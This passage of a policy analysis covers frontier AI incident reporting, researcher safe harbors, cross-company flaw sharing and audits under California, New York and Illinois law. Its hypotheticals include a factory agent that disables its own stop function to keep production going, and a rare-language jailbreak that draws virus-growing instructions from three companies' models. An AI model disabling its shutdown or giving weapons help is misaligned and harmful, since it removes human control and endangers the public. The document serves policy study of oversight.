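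New York therefore seems ready to receive reports, but whether it will have enough people to investigate them is less clear. By September, the state had not said how large the office would be, and any regulations on follow-up reports would have to go through public comment first.

The statute doesn't say whether a 24-hour warning about an imminent danger replaces the 72-hour report to the state, but the office has said that it does not, according to Infobae. The office should therefore hear about the most urgent incidents even if the developer has already called the police. This guidance doesn't bind a court, but a developer that ignored it would struggle to claim that it had misunderstood the law.

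New York's annual reports begin on 1 January 2028, a year after California's, and will cover more. WRFA says they will summarise the incident reports, comment on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the act. The officials who read the incident reports will therefore also propose amendments. In California, Cal OES receives the incident reports, and the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions. Cal OES may share the reports with that department but does not have to.

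### Warning other developers

Both states provide for sharing reports with other parts of government, but neither provides for sharing findings with other developers, which Bommasani and colleagues had also suggested.

| Who might need to know | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| The state's own agencies | Cal OES or the Attorney General may send reports | The DFS office may send reports and internal-use summaries |
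| Federal government | Cal OES or the Attorney General may send reports | The DFS office may send reports and internal-use summaries |
| Other states | Not mentioned | Probably allowed, as other government bodies |
| Other developers | Not mentioned | No duty to warn them, though a regulation might add one |
| The public | Anonymised yearly report, probably online | Anonymised yearly report |

Suppose the factory agent disabled its stop function because its training rewarded it for keeping production going. Several other companies might train their agents the same way. Cal OES would be free to tell the governor, but SB 53 neither requires it to tell those companies nor lists them among the recipients. Cal OES also doesn't have to publish what it learned from a single incident, whereas accident investigators publish what they learn from a plane crash.

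Cal OES could probably issue an anonymised warning. The exemption from the Public Records Act lets the office refuse requests for a report, but does not by itself prohibit officials from describing a danger in general terms. A cautious official might still decide against issuing one, since SB 53 mentions only government recipients.

The events of summer 2026 support the case for wider sharing. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, describes how, after OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. They probably looked because the breach was public. If Hugging Face had said nothing and OpenAI had only filed a confidential report, other companies would have had much less reason to search their own records. But this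 is a single episode, and heavy press coverage may have prompted those searches more than any technical detail did.

Warnings can also cause harm. Attackers may learn from them how to repeat an incident, and other companies may guess who filed the report because the industry is so small. An early report may also be wrong about the cause. These are reasons to limit what a warning includes and who receives it, as cybersecurity agencies already do when they share information about threats, but they do not justify leaving affected companies uninformed.

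A more practical obstacle is that companies have no common way to describe incidents. Matias and Zhang point out that no standards exist for AI incident reports or for the analysis that follows an incident, and argue that efforts at transparency will be unreliable without them. One company might describe an accident like the one in the factory as a loss of control, while another might call it a software permission error. An official who received both reports might not realise that they described the same kind of accident. Matias and Zhang also want reports from companies throughout the supply chain. In the factory case, the agent's maker might know more than the model's developer.

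New York could address part of this without a new law. PolicyRisk lists "sharing plans" among the things the DFS office may require by regulation. If that covers sharing between companies, the office could require developers to explain how they would alert one another. Cal OES has no such power, so California would need a new law.

Sharing between states may be easier to arrange. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for confidential AI safety reports. The idea suits New York, which gave its financial regulator the job of handling these reports. It would help states that receive no reports of their own, but developers whose systems have the same fault would still not hear about it.

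### Triage and the number of reports

In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Cuéllar, Ziosi and ten others name "how to triage information about AI incidents" (deciding which reports need attention first) among the design choices California faces at the start. They expect these choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Co-author Michael Chen has since joined Cal OES, which receives the reports, and Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, one of the companies that have to file them.

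SB 53 doesn't say which reports officials should handle first, and its short form gives them little information for deciding. The most urgent question is whether anyone is still in danger. For the factory accident, that depends on how many similar agents are running and whether the developer has shut them down, and the form covers neither. The next question is whether other companies' models could fail in the same way, which an official can't judge from a short description. Cal OES would have to phone the developer, which might not answer.

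With very few reports, officials could read each one closely and make those calls. Triage will become more important if the legislature adopts Newsom's November recommendations. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that they would extend reporting to loss-of-control cases such as the Hugging Face breach. They would also set a 48-hour deadline, according to CalMatters. Cal OES would then receive more reports, and developers would have less time to work out what happened before writing them.

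As of December 2026, Cal OES does not appear to have disclosed whether it has received any critical safety incident reports, or how many. The annual report due on 1 January 2027 should contain the first official figure, unless the office decides that even a total would reveal too much about a particular company.

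## Reports from the public and from outside researchers

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to Cal OES and, from January 2027, to New York's DFS office, but neither office has to read the reports. Researchers who test AI models had asked for protection from account bans and lawsuits, and for a quick way to tell every affected company about a flaw. Neither state's law provides these.

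### Who can report, and what

The reporting section of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets "a member of the public" report incidents to the state and sets no conditions on who that may be, so a doctor, a customer or a rival company could file a report. New York's act has the same wording, according to IRMI.

Outsiders sometimes learn about an incident, or disclose it, before the developer does. In the factory accident, the worker knows immediately that a machine has broken her hand and could report it to the state that evening. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 breach of its systems before OpenAI did.

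A public report can also reveal that a developer has not reported an incident. If Cal OES read the worker's report in March and had still heard nothing from the developer in April, it could pass the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue a large frontier developer for failing to report.

However, outsiders too can report only critical safety incidents, a category that excludes most flaws and near misses. A September 2025 analysis from the California Legislature describes the channel as one for incidents that "have materialized". That description is slightly too narrow, since a model that deceives its developer can qualify before anyone is hurt, but it is accurate for jailbreaks. A researcher who finds a jailbreak with no known victim therefore has no reportable incident.

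The form is also easier for developers to complete than for anyone else. Everyone has to be asked for the same four items, including why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. The injured worker could describe the accident well, but she may not know whose model the agent runs on or how much computing power was used to train that model. She would also have to argue that the machine's failure to stop was a "loss of control", which might be hard even for the developer's lawyers to decide.

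### What the state does with a public report

Cal OES "shall" review the reports that developers file and "may" review those from the public, so only the first review is mandatory. New York's law uses the same wording, according to IRMI. The difference dates from SB 53's July 2025 draft. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that draft sent the reports to the Attorney General, who could choose whether to read the public's. Legislators kept the distinction when they gave the job to Cal OES.

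The choice also affects the annual summary, which covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. If officials reviewed none of the public's reports, the summary would not have to mention them. The two kinds of report have the same legal status in most other respects. Officials may send either kind to other parts of government, and both are exempt from public records requests.

Neither law requires the state to confirm that it has received a public report, reply to the person who sent it, or tell the developer about it. The Cal OES page for the portal offers confidentiality but does not mention a reply. Officials could do all three voluntarily. If they do not, a worker who sent a report cannot tell whether anyone has read it or whether she should try somewhere else, such as the workplace safety agency.

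SB 53 does not require Cal OES to reply to members of the public who report incidents, though it requires a large frontier developer to send monthly updates to an employee who raises a concern through the company's internal channel. Legislators could have required Cal OES to at least acknowledge each report.

In New York, telling the developer could start the 72-hour deadline, which can begin when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If the DFS office forwarded the worker's account, the developer would probably have learned enough. Otherwise, a developer that had missed the accident could remain unaware of it and have no deadline to meet.

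The discretion has a sensible purpose, because members of the public may send in many complaints about chatbots that gave bad answers, and a small office could not investigate each one properly. That is a reason not to require a full review of every report, but the law could still require an automatic acknowledgement and a quick check for injuries, which would take little work.

New York gives its officials slightly more guidance on the reports they do read. The act suggests that officials deciding whether to pass a report on consider how severe the incident was and whether the danger continues, and it requires them to consider sending the report to the state's Attorney General. This guidance covers reports of critical safety incidents in general, so it applies to reports from both developers and the public.

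### How terms of service deter testing

Most people who use a commercial AI model have to accept the developer's terms of service, which typically forbid any attempt to get dangerous or abusive output. Anyone testing whether a model's safeguards work has to make such an attempt, and may look the same as a criminal in the developer's logs.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviews the policies of seven developers and describes what happens to researchers who test models without permission. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A developer can close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or sue the researcher. Losing the account may be serious, because researchers often need it for their other work.

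The researchers knew of four companies that had suspended accounts during public-interest research: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. In the one case they describe, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult when a company blocks the tester's previous credit card and email address.

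The fear of a ban also affects what researchers study and share. Some test text models rather than image models because images are more likely to cause offence, or wait for somebody else to try a method first. Others share sensitive findings only with close contacts. Many work on models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama, because no company can cut off their access to a model they run on their own computers. Weaknesses in closed models may therefore get too little attention, given how many people use those models.

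This evidence shows that some developers closed researchers' accounts and that other researchers feared losing theirs, but it does not show how much research was lost. Longpre and colleagues based their account on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone the risk had already deterred, so it may understate the problem. The risk of a lawsuit is less well documented than the risk of a ban. As evidence of it, they mainly cite cases against computer security researchers and OpenAI's claim, in its copyright dispute with the *New York Times*, that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

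### The two safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises to anyone who tests the companies' models in good faith and follows their disclosure rules. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue these people. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend their accounts, and would restore any it had suspended by mistake.

In return, researchers would have to:

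- test only the systems that the company's policy covers;
- avoid harming users or looking at other people's data;
- report flaws promptly;
- keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

A safe harbor does little to protect researchers if the company alone decides who has acted in good faith. In early 2024, both Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" on that question. A researcher whose findings embarrassed the company would have to rely on its goodwill when it had most reason to be annoyed. Longpre and colleagues wanted somebody else, such as a court, to be able to judge the researcher's conduct afterwards.

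They suggested two ways to protect researchers' access. Universities or non-profit organisations could vet researchers in advance and give them accounts traceable to the institution, which would be responsible for any misuse. Or the company could suspend an account first and then offer a transparent appeal.

These were proposals for voluntary commitments by companies, not for a state law. Longpre and colleagues looked to government mainly for help with criminal liability, which companies cannot waive. The working group's endorsement in 2025 put the idea before California's legislators, but the group did not say whether the state should require companies to offer a safe harbor or only encourage them to.

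### Why one flaw can affect several companies

The same jailbreak often works on models from different companies. Developers train on much of the same internet text and use similar methods to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, so their models can have the same weaknesses. For example, outside researchers have found that some models are easier to jailbreak in languages with little written text online. This is probably because developers do most of their safety training in English and other widely used languages, and any company that does so could have the same weakness.

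A researcher who finds a flaw that affects several AI companies usually has to tell each one separately. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, cybersecurity bodies and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Several researchers had asked them where to report flaws that affected more than one developer. Often, the researchers had to use several systems, each with its own form.

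The forms differ greatly. One of OpenAI's has seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. People can report anonymously through only three of the 12 reporting systems. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know which model it affects, the version, and how the researcher accessed the model, such as through a website or another company's app. Of these details, most forms collect only the model's name.

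Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share the flaw reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. A company has a commercial reason to withhold a report, since it can fix its own model and leave its rivals exposed.

FLARE-AI is an open-source tool that produces one standard report and can send it to many recipients. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even when it is evidence, so the tool does not accept it and directs these cases to the proper authorities. For other flaws, the researcher must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The tool then suggests recipients, which can include developers, incident databases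 and coordinators such as CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has long passed reports of software flaws to the companies affected.

The tool appeared in June 2026, too late to influence either law. It develops ideas from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper led by Shayne Longpre, including the principle that a reporting system should accept reports of every kind of flaw. Nine of the 12 systems in the 2026 survey already partly follow this principle by accepting reports of weaknesses that have not yet hurt anyone, but the public channels in California and New York accept almost no such reports.

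### A jailbreak that works on three companies' models

Suppose that in March 2027 a university researcher translates a request into a rarely used language and finds that models from three companies give her expert instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Nobody has used the method to cause harm. The table compares what the two laws provide with what would happen if the researchers' proposals were fully in place.

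| Step | Under the proposals | Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | All three companies have promised not to sue or ban researchers who follow their disclosure rules | Each company's terms of service apply, and neither law limits them |
| During testing | If a company suspends her account, she can appeal and get it back | A company can close her account without giving a reason |
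| Writing the report | She writes one standard report that names all three models | The state forms do not fit, so she fills in each company's own form |
| Sending the report | She sends it once, to all three companies and a coordinator | She contacts each company herself, and the states may ignore anything she sends them |
| Warning other companies | The coordinator can alert developers whose models she did not test | Nobody has to warn them |
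| Publishing | She can publish after the agreed period with legal protection | She publishes at her own risk |

She could already use the FLARE-AI tool for the middle steps, because it needs no new law. But she would still lack the promises in the first two rows, and some companies might not accept the standard report.

Reporting the jailbreak to the state could expose the researcher to legal risk. She would have to explain on the form why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and she could not do so truthfully. If she filed anyway, she would be giving the state a written account of how she broke three companies' terms of service, and the office that receives it may forward it to the federal government. Neither state's reporting rules give her immunity. A prosecution seems unlikely, because the US Department of Justice adopted a policy in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith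 security research, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise her not to file.

SB 53 does help her slightly, because she can find a contact address for all three companies. Each time a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that includes a way for people to contact it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law does not require the companies to read her message, answer it or fix the flaw.

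Because reporting involves this much work and risk, she may well tell only one company. That company fixes its model, while the other two remain vulnerable to the same request for months. She might instead post the jailbreak on social media, which would quickly reach all three companies but also anyone who wanted to grow the virus. Longpre and colleagues say that people already post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, partly because reporting channels are confusing.

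If a group later used the method on one of the models and the virus killed 60 people, that model's developer would have to report a critical safety incident. The other two companies would have nothing to report, because their models had not contributed to the deaths. Neither state would have to tell them that their models had the same flaw.

### Whether either idea was ever in the bills

No known draft of SB 53 contains the safe harbor or a duty to pass on information about flaws, so California's legislators cannot be said to have dropped them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the contents of the July 2025 draft item by item and included neither. Before July, the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster.

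The closest provision in the July draft covered firms that large developers paid to help assess or manage catastrophic risk. It would have barred a developer from using a contract or policy to stop such a firm from warning the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the bill's transparency rules. The provision did not protect volunteers or give anyone permission to test a model.

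The committee could have added a safe harbor for researchers that month, but none of its proposed amendments included one. When it added the audit requirement, it quoted the working group's arguments for outside evaluation at length. The working group's recommendation to protect researchers comes only a few paragraphs after the quoted passage, so the committee's staff very likely read it.

In September the committee listed the changes that supporters had made to satisfy the bill's opponents, including removing the audits and taking contractors out of the whistleblower protections. If the bill had ever contained a safe harbor, its removal would almost certainly have been on that list. Judging by the committee's summary of SB 1047, that bill does not appear to have had one either.

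From the start, New York's legislators probably also left out protection for independent researchers and a duty to tell other companies about flaws, though the evidence is thinner. The committee's July comparison with the June 2025 RAISE text covers incident reporting, outside audits, penalties, and whistleblower protections for employees and contractors, but mentions neither of these ideas. The final act's reporting rules, as IRMI reproduces them, let officials send incident reports only to other government bodies.

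No legislator in either state is known to have explained why the bills omit a safe harbor. One plausible reason is that both bills regulate what developers publish and report, whereas a safe harbor would limit a company's rights against its own users. It would also have given industry another reason to oppose bills that already faced a possible veto.

### The objections to a safe harbor

**Cover for malicious users.** If a company caught a criminal extracting weapons instructions, the criminal could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that the safe harbor would depend on what people did, not on who they said they were, an argument they borrow from earlier proposals to protect people who study social media. Anyone who sold a jailbreak, or used it to hurt people, would have broken the safe harbor's conditions and could not rely on it in court.

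That answers the objection well for lawsuits, where a judge can look at the whole record. It works less well for bans, because a company must decide whether to cut off a suspicious account before it can know the user's intentions. Vetting by universities would help, but only for people with the right connections, which the artist who tested Midjourney might not have had. An appeal after suspension seems safer, because the company can cut off access immediately and an honest researcher loses time but eventually gets the account back.

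Two federal laws create much of the legal risk for researchers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access one has. Part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted material. How either law applies to a jailbreak is uncertain. A state cannot change these laws or promise that federal prosecutors will not use them.

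A state could still reduce the risk considerably, because a company's own permission largely determines whether it has a civil claim. Under the commitment that Longpre and colleagues drafted, a company treats good-faith research as "authorized" under the computer fraud law and gives up claims under the copyright law. California could try to require large developers to publish a similar commitment. It could also make bans on good-faith testing in terms of service unenforceable, since contract law is mostly state law. Developers might respond that a state cannot force them to give up federal claims, and a court could agree, especially about the copyright law.

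Researchers could still face criminal liability. The Department of Justice's 2022 policy lowers the risk, but the department could withdraw it, and it concerns security research, which may not include every test for harmful output. The objection is therefore a reason to limit a state safe harbor rather than to reject it. It also has little bearing on account bans, the best-documented threat. A company doesn't need the computer fraud law to close an account, and a state rule guaranteeing researchers an appeal would not depend on that law.

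Developers might say they already welcome outside testers, since by early 2024 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had bug bounties, which pay people for finding weaknesses. OpenAI also extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal.

But these programmes were narrow at the time. Most of the legal protection covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into another person's account, and left out jailbreaks and harmful output. Companies also ran access programmes for researchers, but some applicants never heard back, and contacts inside the company seemed to help.

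The programmes had grown by 2026 but were still uneven. Google's accepted three of the four kinds of prompt attack the company defines and directed reports of harmful content elsewhere. In a 2026 study, Longpre and colleagues, including some at Google and Hugging Face, still described safe harbors for good-faith security researchers as "essential".

A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise at any time. SB 53 might make such a promise slightly more binding, because a large frontier developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own published safety framework. If the company wrote a safe harbor into that framework and then banned a researcher who had followed the safe harbor's rules, the Attorney General could arguably sue. But SB 53 does not require the company to include a safe harbor, and the company could remove it later as long as it published the change and a justification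 within 30 days.

### The objections to passing flaws on

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central system for flaw reports would attract attackers, because it would hold working methods for getting past several companies' safeguards. Their tool reduces this risk by not storing reports on a central server, so only the researcher and the recipients she chooses have copies. They also acknowledge that people could abuse the system if nobody controlled access to it, and that small developers may struggle to process reports written for automated systems.

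The danger of leaks is a good reason not to have Cal OES collect jailbreaks. The office would store some of the industry's most sensitive information, and it has no power to make a company fix anything. The state would not need to hold these reports if a legislature instead required large frontier developers to accept a standard flaw report and forward it to an established coordinator when other companies' models might be affected.

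Such a rule would need to be narrow, because people find jailbreaks constantly and most of them matter little. A duty to forward every one would overwhelm the coordinator. The rule could apply only to flaws that let users get expert help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, which both states already treat as sources of catastrophic risk. It would then cover the researcher's virus instructions but not a prompt that makes a chatbot swear.

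## Independent evaluation and audits

Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act requires a developer to let outsiders test its models or check its safety practices. Large frontier developers only have to publish how they use outside evaluators, and a company that uses none can say so. In July 2025, California's legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire an auditor, but they removed the requirement before the bill passed. Illinois adopted such a requirement a year later.

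### Testing a model and checking a company

An evaluation tests what a model can do, while an audit checks whether the developer follows its own rules.

Suppose a developer promises in its published framework to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to delay any model that answers more than 60% of a set of expert questions correctly. An evaluator would ask the model questions like these and report how well it did. An auditor, who might never use the model, would check the company's records to find out whether staff ran the test, what score they recorded and whether managers released the model anyway.

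A company can pass an audit and fail an outside evaluation, or the reverse. If it sold a model that scored 55%, an auditor would find nothing wrong, even if an evaluator with better questions could show that the model gives dangerous help. If it skipped the test on a harmless model, it would fail the audit although nobody was at risk.

Confusion between audits and outside evaluations appears throughout the record behind SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues noted that some commenters on their draft called outside evaluations "audits". When the Assembly's privacy committee proposed audits, it relied on the working group's argument for independent testing of models, which is different from auditing.

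### SB 1047's auditors

SB 1047 went through at least two versions of an audit duty. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June 2024 version would have required a certificate of compliance before a developer used a covered model or offered it to others. From 2028, an auditor accredited by a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have had to issue the certificate. Because that auditor would have been private, the committee was right in one sense to insist that the bill created no state-sponsored licensing regime, but a developer without a certificate could not have released its model.

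The California Legislature's later *SB 1047* would instead have required a developer to hire an auditor every year, starting in January 2026, to check compliance with the bill's own rules. One of those rules banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an auditor could hardly have signed off without judging how dangerous the model was. An audit would therefore have included some of the work of an evaluation.

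### The July 2025 amendment to SB 53

The version of SB 53 that Senator Wiener published on 8 July 2025 had no audit clause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this arguably the most significant difference between the bill and New York's RAISE Act in its analysis for the 16 July hearing. Wiener agreed to add an audit clause.

From 1 January 2030, every large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor's report would have answered two questions:

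- whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, with any substantial breaches in the past year;
- whether any part of the protocol was too unclear for the auditor to tell.

The second question dealt with a weakness in rules that companies write for themselves. A company that wants to avoid penalties has a reason to promise "appropriate steps" instead of a delay for any model that scores above 60%, because the vaguer promise is almost impossible to break. An auditor who had to list vague passages every year would have put some pressure on companies to write clearer ones.

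The clause gave the auditor a right to see everything the developer had produced to comply with the act, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. It required the audit team to include at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the safety of foundation models. The auditor would have had to send the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days of finishing, and the developer would have had to keep the full report for five years. An auditor who broke the rules, for instance by knowingly leaving a material fact out of the summary, would have faced a fine of up to $10,000.

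The public would have learned little from the summaries, which were exempt from public records requests and would have appeared only in anonymised form in the Attorney General's annual report.

The committee's proposed clause required the auditor to assess only compliance and clarity, not whether the protocol was adequate. Yet the committee wrote that California should foster auditors who could also judge whether developers were using appropriate methods to reduce catastrophic risk. Under the clause, a developer that fully followed a weak protocol would have received a clean report every year.

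The committee's main historical example also supports evaluation much better than it supports the audit the committee proposed. The committee quoted the working group on the energy industry, whose internal research had predicted severe future harms. The working group argued that stronger outside assessment could have helped policymakers limit the damage. The committee wrote instead that independent audits "could have altered the trajectory of the climate crisis". But the public lacked independent evidence about the effects of fossil fuels, and an auditor checking whether an oil company followed its own policies would have had no particular reason to look at its climate forecasts, let alone publish them.

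### Why the clause disappeared

The audit clause was in the bill for less than two months. In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed its removal first among the changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The committee did not say which opponents had objected to audits or what they had said.

The registered opponents at that point included the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Business Software Association. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. None of the letters the committee reproduced mentions the audit clause, because the July letters responded to the text of 8 July, which did not yet contain it, and the September letter to the text of 5 September, which no longer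 did. Any lobbying against the clause took place between those dates, and the committee's two analyses do not record it.

The reasons are easier to identify than the people who gave them. The July analysis repeated doubts about outside evaluation from comments on the working group's March draft, and said people had raised similar doubts about three other California bills on AI audits. Opponents of SB 53 also complained in general terms about compliance costs.

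The committee had already responded to the concern that there were too few auditors by delaying the audit requirement until 2030, four years after the law was due to take effect. It also argued that creating a market that serves the public is part of a government's job, since few firms will train AI auditors until somebody has to hire them. The requirement would have covered roughly five to eight companies, so a handful of firms could have done all the audits.

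In a market that small, a firm with three clients could lose a third of its business if one of them is unhappy with a report. The committee did not discuss this problem. The clause called for an "independent" auditor but did not say what independence required, and the developer would have chosen and paid the auditor.

The lack of settled standards is a serious objection to compulsory evaluation. Experts disagree about which questions show that a model can help make a weapon, so two competent evaluators could reach different conclusions about the same model. This matters less for an audit, because the company has already chosen the test and the threshold. An auditor can establish whether staff ran the test without deciding whether it was the right one. Auditors must still use some judgement, especially about when compliance counts as "substantial", but auditors in other industries routinely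 handle such questions.

Neither of the committee's analyses estimates the cost of an audit. Companies just above the July revenue threshold of $100 million would have found it hardest to pay for one. The same round of amendments that deleted the audits also raised the threshold to $500 million, which excluded the companies that could most plausibly have said they couldn't afford an audit.

These objections would have justified a late start, detailed rules on independence or a review before 2030, but they do not explain very well why the legislature deleted a duty that was more than four years away. The simpler explanation is that Newsom had vetoed a bill with compulsory audits the year before, and SB 53's supporters were dropping whatever might lead him to veto this one.

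The September analysis acknowledged that the deleted audit clause had "aligned with the Working Group's emphasis" on independent evaluation. The alignment was only partial, because an audit differs from an evaluation, but the deletion left SB 53 with no mandatory outside check of any kind.

That matters for enforcement because the enacted law penalises a large frontier developer that does not follow its own framework. In the biological weapons example, the company would break the law by releasing a model that had scored 65%. Without an auditor, the Attorney General would have to learn of the violation from an employee, the company's own publications or a watchdog group that compared those publications with the framework.

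### The missing New York clause

New York's legislators also dropped an audit clause from their bill, most likely before California's committee took it as a model. In July 2025 the committee wrote that the RAISE Act, passed the month before, required independent audits of large developers. But its footnote links to the bill's "A" print, an amended draft, rather than the text the legislature passed.

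A description from the same month suggests that the passed text was different. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) summarised the RAISE Act as a bill that would bar certain risky releases, impose transparency requirements and make companies report safety incidents. It mentioned third-party audits only when describing a Michigan bill introduced by Republican state representative Sarah Lightner. The summary was short and may have left things out, but it would be odd to single out audits as a feature of Michigan's bill if New York had just passed the same requirement. The California committee's September comparison of the two bills is otherwise close to its July one but no longer mentions audits in New York.

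The clause therefore probably disappeared between the A print and the vote on 12 June 2025. If so, it was gone before Governor Hochul's rewrite, which did remove the ban on releasing dangerous models, and the California committee supported its amendment partly by citing a New York duty that no longer existed. No New York legislator is known to have explained the change.

### What large developers still have to disclose

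SB 53 kept two duties that concern outside evaluators, and both apply only to large frontier developers. The developer's published framework must describe its approach to "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, its transparency report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in its assessments.

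A company that uses no third-party evaluators could satisfy both disclosure requirements in two sentences. Its framework could state that it relies on its own staff to assess catastrophic risk and does not currently use third parties. Its transparency report could state that no third-party evaluators were involved. SB 53 would not require the company to change its practice.

The duty is to describe an approach, and a decision to work without third parties is an approach. The word "extent" also naturally includes zero. The committee read the bill the same way, writing that it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The Attorney General might still argue that a company must use third parties, because otherwise it cannot describe how it uses them. Several neighbouring items on the list, such as securing model weights, support that argument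 because they read like things every developer is expected to do.

The July draft would have required much more disclosure. If a contractor had assessed a model, the developer had to publish the results, how much access the contractor had before release and for how long, whether the contractor was independent, and any limits on what the contractor could tell the public or the government. The safety protocol also had to describe how far outsiders could reproduce the developer's own risk assessments.

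Suppose one developer gives a university team two months with a finished model, and the team publishes whatever it finds. Another gives a consultancy four days with an early version, and the consultancy signs an agreement not to discuss the results. Readers could have told these evaluations apart under the July draft, but under the enacted law's shorter wording, both developers might report that an outside evaluator had tested the model for catastrophic risk.

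SB 53 also does not define "third party." A developer can probably count a paid contractor as one, because the July draft used the term for such firms. The working group would have called the contractor a second party.

The trade groups got nearly what they asked for in July, when they wanted developers to publish no more than a brief summary of their evaluations and of "the involvement of third-party assessments, if any". The legislature left out "if any", but those words would hardly have changed the meaning.

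Disclosure may still have some effect, because customers, journalists and insurers can ask a company why it used no outside evaluators when others did. A company that invented an evaluation would risk violating the ban on materially false statements, which covers statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

However, the penalties give companies a reason to promise less outside testing. A company violates SB 53 if its framework promises outside testing of every model and it then skips one, but not if it never made the promise. Lawyers who want to limit the risk of a fine may therefore advise a vaguer promise than the company's engineers would be willing to make.

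New York's duties should be much the same as California's. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the March 2026 amendment brought the RAISE Act "neatly into alignment with California", and New York adopted the framework and transparency duties along with the rest of California's text. The practical difference is that New York's DFS office can write regulations. It could conceivably ask developers for the details that California dropped, such as how long an evaluator had access. A regulation that forced developers to hire auditors would be harder to defend, since New York's legislators considered that duty and left it out.

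### Illinois requires audits

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely mirroring SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the act also requires AI laboratories to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, and that no other US jurisdiction required this.

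Illinois's audits begin in 2028, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by Engine, a group that represents start-ups. Auditors therefore have between 18 months and two and a half years to prepare, compared with the four years that California's committee thought prudent. If there are too few qualified auditors, Illinois will be the first state affected.

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, although it had opposed similar efforts before. It described the bill as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the whole country. The endorsement weakens the claim that audits are too burdensome for the largest frontier developers, though smaller rivals would find the cost harder to absorb. Engine adds that rules for the largest models also affect the start-ups that build products on them.

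Illinois's audits could partly fill the gap in California. The same few companies fall under both laws, and a company is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state. An auditor who checks the company's practices for Illinois will therefore examine much the same promises that SB 53 makes binding in California. KPMG (2026) suggests that the three states' laws could become a national standard in practice. But SB 53 gives California's Attorney General no right to see an Illinois audit, so he would need a subpoena, a voluntary copy or help from Illinois officials.

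### California regulates auditors instead

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that determine who may carry out AI audits and how. Neither law requires developers to have an audit to do business in the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, though the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that companies must undergo one.

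Starting 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California to register first with the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors must list the California laws they audit against, describe their services and supply an operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

The independence rules are much more specific than anything in the July 2025 amendment to SB 53. An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not review its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client company. For example, a safety manager who left an AI developer in March could not audit her former department that October.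 The client still has power over the auditor under these rules because it chooses and pays the auditor.

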